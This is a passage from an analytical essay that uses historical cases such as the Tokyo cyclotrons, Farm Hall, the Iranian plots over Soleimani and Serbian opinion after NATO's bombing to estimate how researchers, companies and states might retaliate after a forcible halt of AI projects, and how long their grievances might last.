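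In both disputes, a company was responding to restrictions by its own government. They are good evidence that an AI company in that position turns to lawyers and lobbyists, but hardly any evidence of what it would do after sabotage or a bombing. Anthropic could appeal to independent judges, keep selling to other customers and hope for better relations with the same officials later. If a foreign state wiped its servers, that state would normally be immune from lawsuits in American courts, and no court order could restore the lost work.

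### The cyclotrons in Tokyo Bay

On 24 November 1945, three months after Japan's surrender, American soldiers arrived at Riken, a research institute in Tokyo, and began cutting up its two cyclotrons. A cyclotron accelerates charged particles, which a magnet keeps on a spiral path, until they are fast enough to change atomic nuclei. The larger machine's magnet weighed about 200 tonnes. The soldiers dumped both machines in the sea. Other troops destroyed cyclotrons at the universities of Osaka and Kyoto. By the usual count, the Americans destroyed five machines in all, one of them unfinished.

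Yoshio Nishina had built the cyclotrons at Riken, and Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the cyclotron, had helped him get the large magnet. During the war Nishina had also led a small, unsuccessful army project to enrich uranium for a bomb, but it used another method, and the cyclotrons could not have produced enough material for a weapon. After the surrender he asked the occupation authorities to let him use the machines for research in fields such as biology and medicine. They agreed, then changed their minds. When the soldiers came, Nishina protested that the machines had nothing to do with bombs and represented ten years of his life. He appealed to the American headquarters, but the appeal failed because the order had come from Washington.

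The destruction infuriated American scientists. A group at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium, called it a crime against mankind, and others compared it to burning libraries. Many were already campaigning against army control of atomic research, so the news also suited their cause.

In December the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, publicly admitted that destroying the cyclotrons had been a mistake. The order had gone out in his name, but he had not seen it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted that his office was responsible. The military chiefs had earlier told the army only to seize the cyclotrons.

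Nishina stayed in Japan. He described the episode in an American magazine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in 1947, and kept Riken going partly by making penicillin. In 1950 he received radioactive isotopes from the United States. He died in January 1951. Lawrence visited Japan that May and encouraged the physicists to rebuild. Riken had a new, small cyclotron in 1952, the year the occupation ended, and Osaka and Kyoto rebuilt theirs within a few years.

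It is hard to know how much Nishina and his colleagues resented the Americans. The United States governed Japan and censored its press until 1949, so anyone who wanted revenge could not take it and had good reason to keep quiet. The cyclotrons were also a small loss in a country where American bombs had killed hundreds of thousands of people. Still, Nishina learned within weeks that many American colleagues were on his side and that the American government regretted what it had done. Researchers in the halting actor's home country could offer their foreign colleagues the same sympathy, even if the actor refused to admit a mistake.

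### Farm Hall

The Allies halted Germany's nuclear research too. In April 1945 an American unit found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, dismantled it and took away its uranium. British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 until January 1946, and recorded them with hidden microphones. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, are a rare record of what researchers said in private after their work was halted.

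On 6 August the ten heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Some refused at first to believe it. They argued about why they had failed, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had not really wanted to succeed. When they talked about the future, they mostly worried about their families and careers, and hardly mentioned revenge. They wondered whether the Allies would let them do physics in Germany, and whether the Russians might offer them work.

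Most of the ten detained German nuclear scientists did very well afterwards. Otto Hahn won a Nobel Prize while still in custody and later became president of the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading research organisation. Werner Heisenberg ran its physics institute. Paul Harteck moved to the United States in 1951. The Allies restricted applied nuclear research in West Germany until 1955. Karl Wirtz then helped to design a research reactor at Karlsruhe, while Kurt Diebner and Erich Bagge worked on a nuclear-powered ship. In 1957 six of the ten were among 18 scientists who signed a declaration refusing to help make nuclear weapons for West Germany.

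These physicists resumed their work with permission after about ten years, and none is known to have retaliated. But they had lost less than a successful laboratory would have, since their reactor had never worked, and the Allies soon gave them respectable jobs that retaliation would have put at risk.

In March 1945, American bombers destroyed a uranium plant in Oranienburg, near Berlin, mainly to keep it from the advancing Soviet army. The Soviets took Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production there. He helped them make the uranium metal for their first bomb and received one of their highest honours. He was effectively a prisoner, so his work is not evidence that he wanted revenge, but it does show how bombing a plant and leaving its experts behind can help a rival.

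Resentment probably played a larger part in the career of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials suspected him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance, which cut him off from much of his work. They then kept him from leaving the country until 1955, when he went to China. He led its missile programme and never returned to the United States. He might have gone back to China anyway, but the way the Americans treated him gave him a strong reason to use his skills on its behalf.

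### From lawsuits to violence

| Channel | Firms | Researchers | Evidence about AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Exxon, Havana Docks, Anthropic | Mostly in support of a company | Documented, against a company's own government |
| Lobbying and protest | Cuban claimants, Anthropic | American physicists over the cyclotrons | Documented |
| Emigration | Possible, but costly | Harteck | Conjecture as a response to a halt |
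| Work for another state | Possible through sales or a new owner | Qian; Riehl under duress | Conjecture |
| Secret continuation | Difficult without a government's help | Jafar in Iraq | Conjecture |
| Violence | Indirect, by urging a government to act | One disputed case | Conjecture |

Companies do best in the first two channels because they have money and can wait. A firm can also get help from a powerful home government, as Nexperia's Chinese owner did when China blocked the company's exports. Lobbying may even lead to violence. In the early 1950s Guatemala expropriated land from the American company United Fruit, which campaigned in Washington against the Guatemalan government. The CIA organised that government's overthrow in 1954. Historians disagree about how much the company influenced the decision, since the Eisenhower administration feared communism anyway. A halted AI company might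 similarly find officials who wanted to retaliate for their own reasons.

Researchers can leave more easily than companies. In 2001, as the American government prepared to restrict funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, Roger Pedersen, a leading scientist in the field, moved from California to Cambridge, England. But emigrating helps only if some country still allows the research, and a worldwide halt would be designed to leave no such country.

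Some firms and researchers would probably try to continue in secret. After the Soviet government suppressed genetics in 1948, a few geneticists carried on in the nuclear programme's laboratories, where the authorities needed their knowledge of radiation. AI researchers could hide theoretical work more easily than the geneticists could, since it needs only paper and a modest computer. They would find it much harder to hide the chips and electricity needed to train a large model.

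Violence by researchers over lost work is extremely rare. In the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme, scientists were the victims of the violence. The nearest case of a researcher turning to violence may be Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist. The FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, partly because he feared for the future of his vaccine programme. He killed himself in 2008 before he could stand trial, and some scientists doubt the evidence against him. Even on the FBI's account, he wanted to save his programme, and the people who died had done nothing to threaten it.

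AI researchers have so far objected to how governments wanted to use AI by signing letters, supporting lawsuits and resigning. Nolan reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the company's contract with the Pentagon. All of these researchers could still work in the field. Any prediction of what they would do if a foreign power closed it altogether is a guess based on older cases.

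Governments have worried most that unemployed experts will work for another state. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a study published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, though few Russian scientists are known to have actually gone. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say they would consider it. This suggests that steady, permitted work would keep many halted AI researchers from helping a government restart its programme. Providing that work would also cost far less than finding and destroying the programme later.

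## Whether retaliation follows leaders out of office

The halted parties might blame the state that carried out the halt, the office that ordered it, or the individuals behind it. If they blame the state, they can retaliate through trade, law or force no matter who governs it. If they blame the office, the danger passes from the old president to the new one. If they blame individuals, the leaders and engineers behind the halt remain at risk in retirement, when they have no forces to command and must depend on bodyguards.

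### The car bomb in Kuwait

George H. W. Bush, who had led the 1991 war against Iraq, left the White House in January 1993 and visited Kuwait that April to celebrate the victory. Kuwaiti police arrested 17 people over an alleged plot to kill him and seized a Land Cruiser containing more than 80 kilograms of plastic explosive.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The FBI Laboratory* (1997) describes the evidence against Iraq. Two Iraqi suspects told FBI agents that Iraqi intelligence officers had recruited them, and one of them, Wali al-Ghazali, said Bush was the target. The bomb's remote-control firing mechanism matched those in two known Iraqi bombs. The CIA also had reports that Iraqi intelligence planned to kill Bush now that he was a private citizen, and that Saddam Hussein wanted to take personal revenge and to intimidate Kuwait and other Arab states. If those reports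 were right, leaving office did not protect Bush and may have made him a more tempting target.

On 26 June American warships fired 23 cruise missiles at the Iraqi intelligence headquarters in Baghdad. Three hit nearby homes and killed eight civilians, according to Hersh's *A Case Not Closed* (1993). President Clinton said Iraq had targeted Bush "because of actions he took as President" (Clinton Library), and he called the plot an attack on all Americans. A White House briefing (American Presidency Project) described the issue as "the guilt of a government", whatever the Kuwaiti court decided about the suspects. The United States thus used force on behalf of a former president who was by then a private citizen. An actor that halted rival AI projects and then dissolved itself could not do this for its former leaders.

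Journalists soon questioned the evidence. Hersh called the public case "seriously flawed" and cited a leaked CIA study suggesting that Kuwait might have "cooked the books". The Independent pointed out that most of the accused were whisky smugglers. An FBI chemist, Frederic Whitehurst, alleged that a superior had misreported his analysis of the explosives. The Justice Department's inspector general rejected his allegation and found that the chemical analysis had little influence on the decision to strike, though some reports had ignored possible differences between the explosives.

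After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Pentagon researchers searched 600,000 pages of captured Iraqi documents. The documents recorded other assassination plots in detail, but the researchers found nothing about killing Bush, according to the Daily Herald's *Inside Saddam's intelligence files*. Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, said he would not be surprised if the Iraqis had destroyed such an embarrassing record.

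In *History rewrite*, Clarke (2024) defends the original finding, which he helped to reach when he led the White House review of the plot in 1993. He notes that the missing records would have been in the building the American missiles hit. He also answers the writer Steve Coll's suggestion that Kuwait might have found an abandoned Iraqi truck bomb and used it to mislead investigators. The truck had belonged to a Kuwaiti ministry, and the CIA concluded that retreating Iraqi troops had taken it back to Iraq. Iraq was probably responsible, because the bomb's electronics are hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that Saddam personally ordered the attack is weaker.

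### Revenge for Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. He commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad, and many Iranians revered him. Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq five days later, but its leaders kept promising revenge. In February 2023 the Guards' missile commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said on television that he hoped to kill Trump, former secretary of state Mike Pompeo and the officers who had given the order.

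By then American prosecutors had charged a member of the Guards, Shahram Poursafi. According to the Justice Department's *Member of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Charged with Plot*, he began trying to arrange the murder of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, in October 2021. From Tehran he offered $250,000, then $300,000, and mentioned a further job worth $1 million, but the person he was trying to hire was an informant. Poursafi said he was sorry that the murder would not happen by the anniversary of Soleimani's death. Prosecutors made the charges public in August 2022, and Poursafi remained at large. Iran denied the plot. A source close to Pompeo told Axios that the Justice Department had confirmed to Pompeo that he was the second target (Axios' *Source* (2022)).

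Bolton had left the White House in September 2019, four months before the drone strike. He was a prominent advocate of overthrowing Iran's government, and Poursafi knew his office address and believed his home had no guards. The plotters seem to have blamed a broad group of officials and chosen among those they could reach. An engineer who resigned before their employer halted rival projects might therefore still be a target.

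Prosecutors described two plots in 2024 that involved Trump, who was then out of office and campaigning to return. In the first, a Pakistani man named Asif Merchant paid $5,000 to two undercover FBI agents posing as hitmen. A jury convicted him in March 2026, and on 17 November a judge sentenced him to 330 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Iranian Intelligence Agent Sentenced to Over 27 Years in Prison* (2026) reports that he admitted the motive was revenge for Soleimani's death. He believed Trump would be the target, but said it could also have been President Biden or Nikki Haley, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Neither Biden nor Haley was in government when Soleimani died, which suggests that the anger extended to American politicians more broadly.

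Merchant's own role is less clear. The Justice Department says he admitted joining the Guards voluntarily, but he claimed they drove him to it, according to AP's *Man gets more than 27 years in US prison for assassination plot* (2026). AP's *A trial seeks to tie Iranian paramilitary to alleged assassination plot* (2026) reports that his lawyer stressed at trial that the FBI had not recorded the interview in which Merchant described his Iranian handler. But jurors did hear recordings of his meetings with the undercover agents.

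The other alleged plot is more relevant to retaliation after a leader leaves office. A Guards official gave Farhad Shakeri, who lived in Tehran, seven days to produce a plan to kill Trump, according to court papers described in NDTV's *How Iran Plotted To Assassinate Trump Before He Struck Back*. If Shakeri could not, the Guards would wait until after the election, because the official expected Trump to lose and then be easier to kill, just as the invented ministry was easier to retaliate against after the handover. This account is weaker evidence than the Merchant recordings because it comes from Shakeri's own conversations with the FBI. NDTV also reports a 15-year sentence for Carlisle Rivera, whom Shakeri recruited in New York, but Rivera's case concerned a plan to murder the dissident journalist Masih Alinejad.

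The killing of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei in February 2026 gave Iran a much stronger motive for revenge. In June 2025, before the war, Grand Ayatollah Naser Makarem Shirazi had ruled that anyone who threatened the supreme leader was an enemy of God, and such a ruling does not expire when an offender leaves office. *3 charged in Iranian-backed ‘campaign of terror’ targeting nearly 20 sites* (Viviani, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 prosecutors charged three foreigners with plotting nearly 20 attacks in the United States and Europe with the backing of groups linked to Iran. The alleged targets were places rather than people, and the war alone could have motivated such attacks. Trump is still president, so it is too early to know whether anyone will pursue him over Khamenei's killing after he leaves office.

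### Who pays for the bodyguards

Pompeo automatically received 180 days of protection when he left office in January 2021. After that, the State Department had to renew it every 60 days. Protecting him and Brian Hook, who had been the administration's envoy on Iran, cost $13.1 million between August 2021 and February 2022, according to Lee (2022), in *The U.S. pays $2 million a month to protect Pompeo, aide*. The Washington Examiner's *State Department memo outlines high cost of protecting Pompeo* puts the monthly cost at about $2 million for Pompeo and $175,000 for Hook. Iran International reported that by January 2024 the department had extended Pompeo's protection 13 times and Hook's 16 times, and still called the threats against them "serious and credible".

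Trump ended Bolton's protection within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Two days later, according to AP's *Trump revokes protections for former Secretary of State Mike Pompeo* (2025), officials told Pompeo and Hook that theirs would stop at 11 that night. Trump's explanation, quoted by Newsday, was that the government should not have to guard people for the rest of their lives. He also removed the guards of Mark Milley, the country's top general when Soleimani died. Hubbard's *Sen. Mark Warner says Trump decision to remove security detail* (2025) reports that Senator Mark Warner called the decisions "all about retribution". Bolton and Milley had both become critics of Trump.

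A successor may also have diplomatic reasons to play down a threat. In March 2022 the Washington Examiner reported that the Biden administration appeared to be holding back charges over the Bolton plot to avoid upsetting nuclear talks with Iran. Prosecutors announced the charges five months later.

Protection would be harder to arrange for a large group. If a halting actor had 50 leaders and engineers who needed guards, protecting them would cost $1.2 billion a year at Pompeo's rate and about $105 million at Hook's. A large state could pay either sum, but a coalition that dissolved itself would have to set the money aside beforehand. It would also need guards whom a hostile successor could not dismiss.

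### Udham Singh's wait

On 13 April 1919, troops under Brigadier General Reginald Dyer opened fire without warning on a crowd in a walled garden in Amritsar, British India. A British inquiry counted 379 dead, and Indian estimates reached about 1,000. Michael O'Dwyer, the lieutenant governor of Punjab, approved of the shooting, though he had not ordered it, and kept defending it after he retired to England.

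Udham Singh, a Punjabi revolutionary, shot O'Dwyer dead at a public meeting in London on 13 March 1940, nearly 21 years after the massacre. He also wounded three men, including Lord Zetland, the serving secretary of state for India, who had played no part in the massacre. Singh apparently blamed both O'Dwyer and the government he had served. Britain hanged Singh that July. Historians disagree about whether he was present at the massacre. He had spent several years in prison in India for illegally possessing guns and reached London only in the 1930s, so a lack of earlier opportunity may explain the delay as much as patience does.

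Singh needed only a revolver and a way into the meeting. No state had sent him, and a peace settlement between governments would not have bound him. In 2022 American prosecutors charged another private individual, an Iraqi supporter of the Islamic State group living in Ohio, with plotting to kill George W. Bush. He blamed Bush for the deaths and turmoil that followed the invasion of Iraq 19 years earlier. He had confided in FBI informants and later pleaded guilty.

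### Leaders who attacked nuclear programmes

Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, resigned in 1983 and died of heart failure in 1992. No Iraqi plot against him has come to light, though Iraqi agents were capable of such a killing and murdered exiles abroad in those years. Ehud Olmert, who ordered the bombing of Syria's reactor, left office in 2009, and no Syrian plot against him is publicly known. The New York Times reported that Barack Obama expanded the Stuxnet operation, but Iran is not known to have targeted him for it.

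| Person | Act | Known plot after leaving office | Time from act to plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin | Bombing of Osirak, 1981 | None | – |
| Olmert | Bombing of Syria's reactor, 2007 | None | – |
| Obama | Stuxnet, as reported | None over Stuxnet | – |
| George H. W. Bush | Gulf War, 1991 | Car bomb in Kuwait; some dispute Iraq's role | About two years |
| George W. Bush | Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Plot by an Islamic State supporter | 19 years |
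| Trump | Killing of Soleimani, 2020 | Two alleged plots | More than four years |
| Pompeo | Served as secretary of state when Soleimani died | One alleged plot | Nearly two years |
| O'Dwyer | Defended the Amritsar massacre, 1919 | Singh killed him | Nearly 21 years |
| Dyer | Ordered the shooting at Amritsar | None; he died in 1927 | – |

None of the three leaders in the table who attacked nuclear programmes faced a known plot over it, compared with five of the six people blamed for deaths. These figures should not be treated as rates, because the second group was included largely for its famous plots. A list of every leader who ordered a killing would include many whom nobody tried to murder. Trump and Pompeo also shared one grievance and one enemy, so their cases are not really independent.

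The count of zero is just as unreliable. If half of all leaders who destroyed nuclear facilities later became targets, there would still be a one in eight chance (0.5³) that three such leaders all escaped. Some plots may also have remained secret. The authorities learned of Poursafi's and Merchant's plans because both tried to hire men who were informants or agents. A government that considered a murder but dropped the idea before hiring anyone might leave no public trace. Guards can also deter attempts, so Begin's quiet retirement may reflect Israeli security more than Iraqi indifference.

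The record can also overstate retaliation. American officials had political reasons to blame Iraq in 1993 and Iran later, and a sting operation may produce a plot from vague talk that would otherwise have come to nothing.

### Wrecked buildings and dead people

The cases suggest that people pursue former leaders more often for killing someone they revere than for destroying a facility. The most useful comparison is between Begin and the elder Bush, because Saddam's government had a motive to retaliate against both. It is not known to have tried to kill Begin, who ordered the destruction of its reactor, but it probably did try to kill Bush, who led a war that killed many thousands of Iraqis and humiliated Saddam. However, Bush may also have been easier to reach, since he had travelled to a country on Iraq's border, while Begin lived in Israel.

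Iranian agents have, however, considered a former Israeli leader as a target, again over a prominent person's death. In 2024 Israel arrested one of its own citizens, Moti Maman, after Iranian agents had smuggled him into Iran. The agents had discussed killing senior Israelis in revenge for the death of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran, and had raised former prime minister Naftali Bennett as a possible target.

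The pattern has exceptions. The dead at Amritsar were mostly ordinary people, so victims do not have to be famous to be avenged. Killing a revered man also does not always endanger the leader who approved it. American newspapers reported in 2015 that Israel and the CIA had jointly killed Hezbollah's Imad Mughniyeh while Olmert was prime minister. Hezbollah promised to avenge him, but no plot against Olmert is known to have followed.

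Hook is the exception that most undermines a halting actor's hope of avoiding revenge by avoiding bloodshed. Lee describes him as a public face of the sanctions on Iran, and the State Department attributed the threats against him to his official duties. Sanctions destroy livelihoods without bombing anyone, much as a bloodless AI halt would. But Hook also served in the administration that killed Soleimani, so nobody can say how much danger he would have faced for the sanctions alone.

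On this evidence, the actor's leaders would also be safer after leaving office if the halt killed no one. The death of a celebrated AI scientist would be especially dangerous for them, because people in the halted country would mourn the scientist and want revenge.

### Arrest abroad

Leaders also lose some legal protection when they leave office. A serving head of government or foreign minister is immune from criminal prosecution in other countries' courts, but a former one generally keeps immunity only for official acts. In 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that even this remaining immunity did not fully protect Augusto Pinochet from charges of torture.

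Tzipi Livni was Israel's foreign minister during the Gaza war of 2008–09. In December 2009, when she was leader of the opposition, lawyers acting for Palestinian victims persuaded a London magistrate to issue a warrant for her arrest on suspicion of war crimes. The court withdrew it after learning that she was not in Britain. The embarrassed British government changed the law in 2011 to require the chief prosecutor's consent before private parties could obtain such a warrant.

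Livni benefited from Britain's wish to stay on good terms with Israel, but the former leaders of a dissolved coalition might have no government willing to intervene for them. If the halt had killed nobody, they would have less to fear from courts in uninvolved countries, which can seldom try a foreigner for destroying property in another foreign country. A state whose projects were halted could still charge them under its own laws against sabotage or hacking, as the United States charged the Iranians it accused of attacking its banks. Any engineers charged with carrying out the halt would have to avoid every country that might extradite them.

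## How fast grievances fade, and what makes them last

The people who ran a halt would need guards, and would have to avoid certain airports, for as long as the halted parties stayed angry enough to pursue them. Psychologists have tracked individuals' anger over a few months, and pollsters have asked whole nations about wars that ended decades earlier. Most individuals and some nations calm down, but other nations stay angry or grow angrier, and an actor that halted rival projects would need to know why.

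### The forgiveness curve

The best measurements come from American students who had recently been hurt by someone. For *On the Form and Function of Forgiving* (2010), McCullough, Luna and colleagues followed 372 of them. The offenders were mostly boyfriends, girlfriends and friends who had cheated, insulted the student or betrayed a secret. Up to 21 times, the students answered the same 18 questions about whether they wanted to avoid the offender, wished them well or wanted revenge. In a second study, 125 students answered daily for up to three weeks, and half of them answered once more about three months later.

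Resentment fell quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Of the simple curves that the researchers compared, a logarithmic one fitted best:

resentment after t days = starting level − b × ln(t)

Here b is a person's rate of forgiving. The logarithm of t grows by the same amount each time t is multiplied by the same number, so each equal increase takes longer than the last. Over the first 91 days, the typical student's odds of giving a more hostile answer instead of the next milder one fell about sevenfold. A second sevenfold fall would take until day 91 × 91, nearly 23 years after the offence.

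Nobody has observed those 23 years, since the researchers followed no student for more than six months. In both studies, a U-shaped curve, on which resentment eventually rises again, fitted the answers better. McCullough and colleagues rejected it because it implies that resentment would grow without limit, and they attributed its good fit to having questioned people too often in the first weeks. That is reasonable, but it means the long tail is supported by theory rather than data.

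If the curve does hold, a person forgives ten times more slowly ten years after an offence than one year after it. McCullough and colleagues note that many clinicians believe the opposite, that forgiving gets easier once people have had time to put an offence in perspective. An actor that halted rival AI projects should not assume that a grievance that has lasted a decade will soon disappear.

The wish for revenge seems to fade before distrust does. Students were least likely to agree that they wished something bad would happen to the offender, and much more likely to say that they did not trust the offender. Two smaller studies in McCullough, Fincham and Tsang's *Forgiveness, Forbearance, and Time* had found that resentment fell over the weeks but goodwill did not grow. If a ministry whose AI project was halted followed the same pattern, it would lose interest in punishing anyone while still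 wanting a hidden laboratory in case of another halt.

Students forgave more slowly when they thought the offence was deliberate and the offender was to blame. They forgave faster if they still valued the relationship. An apology helped in the first study but made no clear difference in the second. A forcible halt is deliberate, and the actor responsible is usually known, so both factors would work against forgiveness. The halting actor could still influence how much the halted parties valued their relationship with it afterwards, for example by trading with them.

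About one student in twenty became less forgiving over time. If a halt ended the work of 10,000 researchers and the same share became less forgiving, that would be 500 people. Any one of them could retaliate alone, as Udham Singh did. The share could well be higher, since losing a career is worse than most of what these students had suffered. McCullough and colleagues say they do not know whether their results apply to grave harms such as political persecution.

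### Vietnam, Serbia and Iran

A nation's opinion changes when people forgive, but also as old people die and young ones grow up. The war with the United States killed well over a million Vietnamese. In 2014, 39 years after it ended, 76 per cent of Vietnamese, and 89 per cent of those under 30, had a favourable opinion of the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *40 years after fall of Saigon, Vietnamese see U.S. as key ally* (2015).

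Youth explains only part of Vietnam's favourable view of the United States. Two-thirds of Vietnamese were born after the war (Fulcrum, 2021), but more than six in ten people aged 50 and over also viewed the United States favourably. They had lived through the war and had either changed their minds or been on the American side to begin with.

Vietnam had good reasons to value its relationship with the United States. By 2014 the United States was its largest export market, and Pew found that Vietnamese considered China the greatest threat to their country's future. Vietnam had also won the war and got the reunification it fought for, whereas a halted party would remain without its AI. The United States kept an embargo on Vietnam until 1994, and no comparable polls exist from those years, so nobody can say whether opinion improved steadily or only once trade resumed. People in a one-party state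 may also be careful about what they tell pollsters.

More recent polling suggests that Vietnamese opinion depends on what the United States does today. The Thaiger's *Southeast Asia leans toward China over US, 2026 survey finds* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of Vietnamese respondents would side with the United States if they had to choose. The pollsters surveyed only people they had screened for education and interest in current affairs. Fulcrum's *When US Leadership Loses Its Sheen* (2026) finds growing concern about American power in the same survey, with Vietnam among the countries where it is most pronounced.

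Serbian opposition to joining NATO has grown over time rather than faded. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 to drive its forces out of Kosovo, then a Serbian province with an Albanian majority. In December 2008, nearly ten years later, 28 per cent of Serbs wanted to join the alliance and 55 per cent did not, according to Vuksanović's *Through The Eyes of a Serb*. By March 2018, 10 per cent were in favour and 84 per cent were opposed (Periskopi, *84 per cent of Serbs do not want NATO membership*, 2018).

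A second 2018 poll, by a different organisation, found only 68 per cent against NATO membership, with 21 per cent undecided (Periskopi's *Serbia's NATO bombing, reason why 68 % Serbs oppose membership this alliance* (2018)). Leaving out the undecided removes most of the disagreement between the two polls. Among Serbs who took a side, opposition was 66 per cent in 2008 and between 86 and 89 per cent in the two 2018 polls. It was 89 per cent in the polls reported by ANSA (2019), the Italian news agency, and by N1's *Institute for European Affairs* (2022), and in a December 2025 poll from the Serbian journal NSPM. Opposition therefore rose in the second decade after the bombing and then stayed level.

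Asking Serbs whether they would accept an apology from NATO comes closer to measuring grievance than asking whether they want to join it, since people can oppose membership without resentment, for instance because they prefer neutrality. In annual polls by the Institute for European Affairs in Belgrade, the share who would not accept an apology was 62 per cent in 2018, 64 per cent in 2019 and 57 per cent in 2022. In 2022, 44 per cent also thought it was still too early for reconciliation, while 37 per cent favoured it.

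Serbia's loss of Kosovo has continued since the bombing ended in 1999. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and in NSPM's poll 76 per cent of Serbs still considered it part of Serbia or occupied territory that would return. The loss also affects Serbian opinion of the European Union. Kosmo's *Aktuelle EU-Umfrage* (2026) reports that 48 per cent would vote to join, but 60 per cent would oppose joining if Serbia first had to recognise Kosovo.

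Politicians have also kept the anger going. Vuksanović describes how nationalist parties have used NATO as a scapegoat since the early 2000s, and how media close to the ruling party have routinely attacked it since 2014. Many people now greatly overestimate the death toll. The Humanitarian Law Center, a Belgrade group that lists the dead by name, counted 754. In the 2022 poll, only 5 per cent of respondents chose that figure, while 36 per cent thought more than 5,000 people had died.

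Even so, Serbia has not retaliated against the countries that bombed it. In 2021 its army took part in 14 exercises with NATO members and partners and only 4 with Russia, according to Vuksanović. An actor that halted rival AI projects could face similar hostility for decades without anyone attacking it.

Iran's grievance over the 1953 coup had worse consequences. In August of that year the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddegh, the prime minister who had nationalised Iran's oil. The shah then ruled for 25 years with American support. When President Carter let the exiled shah into the United States for medical treatment in October 1979, students in Tehran seized the American embassy. They said they feared that its diplomats were planning another coup, and the one 26 years earlier had given them a reason to expect it.

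There is no series of opinion polls on the 1953 coup in Iran like the Serbian one. The closest evidence is a poll from September 2002, in which about three quarters of Iranians supported talks with the United States. The authorities jailed the pollsters. Iran's rulers kept citing Mosaddegh's fall as proof that nobody should trust the Americans, although some leading clerics had turned against him before the coup. In 2000 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, acknowledged the American role in the coup, but relations did not improve for long. The state's rhetoric about the coup is therefore a poor guide to how many Iranians still resent it, but any retaliation would come from the state.

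### What grandchildren inherit

In May 1944 the Soviet government deported the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority, to Central Asia. ECMI, a European research centre on minorities, puts the number at about 200,000 and cites estimates that between 27 and 46 per cent of them died within three years. The survivors could not return until 1989.

In 2014, seventy years after the Soviet authorities deported the Crimean Tatars, Lupu and Peisakhin surveyed about 300 Tatar families to learn whether the deportation still affected people who had never experienced it. They interviewed survivors, their children and their grandchildren, and published the results in *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations* (2017). The authorities had deported all the Tatars, leaving no group that had stayed behind, so Lupu and Peisakhin compared families that had lost relatives on the journey or in exile with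 families that had suffered less. Hunger and disease had killed people more or less at random, so the families probably differed little in other ways.

Among Tatars, the grandchildren of people who had suffered more identified more strongly with their ethnic group, took a more active part in politics and were more hostile to Russia. An earlier version of the study, Lupu and Peisakhin (2015), found that they were also more likely to see themselves as victims and to consider the Russian state a threat. In Good Authority, Lupu and Peisakhin attribute at least some of young Tatars' hostility to Russia directly to what their grandparents went through.

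The timing of the survey probably strengthened the results, because family stories about Moscow are easier to pass on when Russia has just taken over again. Russia had annexed Crimea that March, and the interviewers asked whether people had begun to fear for their future since the referendum on joining Russia. The comparison also relies on survivors' memories of deaths seven decades earlier, and the more embittered families may have remembered more.

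Not every effect lasted. Lupu and Peisakhin found that the deportation had not made the grandchildren more religiously radical. In a 2021 study, Francisco Villamil found weaker transmission in Spain. Killings by Franco's side in the civil war raised the left-wing vote decades later, but mainly where secret opposition networks had survived the dictatorship and kept the memory alive. Elsewhere, the killings had little effect on how later generations voted.

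A study of Ukraine by Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov (2019) comes closest to the situation after a handover. It found that places that had suffered more in Stalin's famine of 1932–33 behaved more loyally towards Moscow than places that had suffered less, as long as Moscow could credibly punish them. When that threat receded, they opposed Moscow more. Fear had hidden the grievance without ending it, so an actor that halted rival projects could not treat obedience before the handover as evidence of forgiveness.

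AI researchers would be unusual victims because they aren't a single national or ethnic group, and most would keep their homes and families. Few children would grow up hearing about a cancelled training run. National humiliation would pass down more easily, through schools and anniversaries. Companies don't need either to keep their claims alive, because the law preserves them, as it has preserved companies' claims against Cuba.

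### Germany and Japan after two world wars

Governments have twice forbidden Germany to develop its most dangerous technology. The results differed so much that people often cite them as proof that harsh terms cause revenge and generous ones prevent it.

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks, submarines and an air force. It set no date for lifting these limits. It described Germany's disarmament as a step towards a general limitation of arms, but the other powers never agreed on one. When the last Allied inspectors left in January 1927, German officers were already training pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and they later tested tanks near Kazan. Hitler openly repudiated the limits in March 1935.

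In the 1920s, German nationalists took revenge on other Germans. In August 1921 they murdered Matthias Erzberger, who had signed the armistice, and in June 1922 they murdered Walther Rathenau, the foreign minister, who had argued for complying with the Treaty of Versailles. Officials who formally give up a halted AI programme may likewise be in more danger than the foreigners who demanded it, because their angry countrymen can reach them.

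German resentment of the Treaty of Versailles was widespread throughout the 1920s, yet the Nazis won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928. They won 37 per cent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. By then the Allies had withdrawn from the Rhineland five years early and agreed to cancel nearly all of Germany's reparations. Resentment alone had not brought a party seeking revenge to power, and that party still gained power after the Allies had removed some of the causes of resentment.

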